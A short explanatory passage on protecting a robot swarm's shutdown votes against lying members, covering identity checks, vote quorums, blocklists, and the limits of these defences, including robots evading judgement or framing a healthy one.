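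The swarm must agree before shutting a robot down, and the defences could be combined to protect that decision. Fingerprints or signed identities would limit each robot to one vote. Requiring at least 2L + 1 votes would protect the verdict from up to L liars, and the L + 1 rule would protect it as it spread. A blocklist could exclude robots caught in an obvious lie. The main drawback is that some cases would never reach a verdict. To withstand four liars, the swarm would need nine votes on every suspect, so a hostile robot could escape judgement by staying where fewer than nine others could see it.

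Honest votes would still not prevent every kind of framing. Several hostile robots could surround a healthy one and stop it from moving. Its neighbours would correctly report that it was standing still while the others drove, and the detector would flag it.
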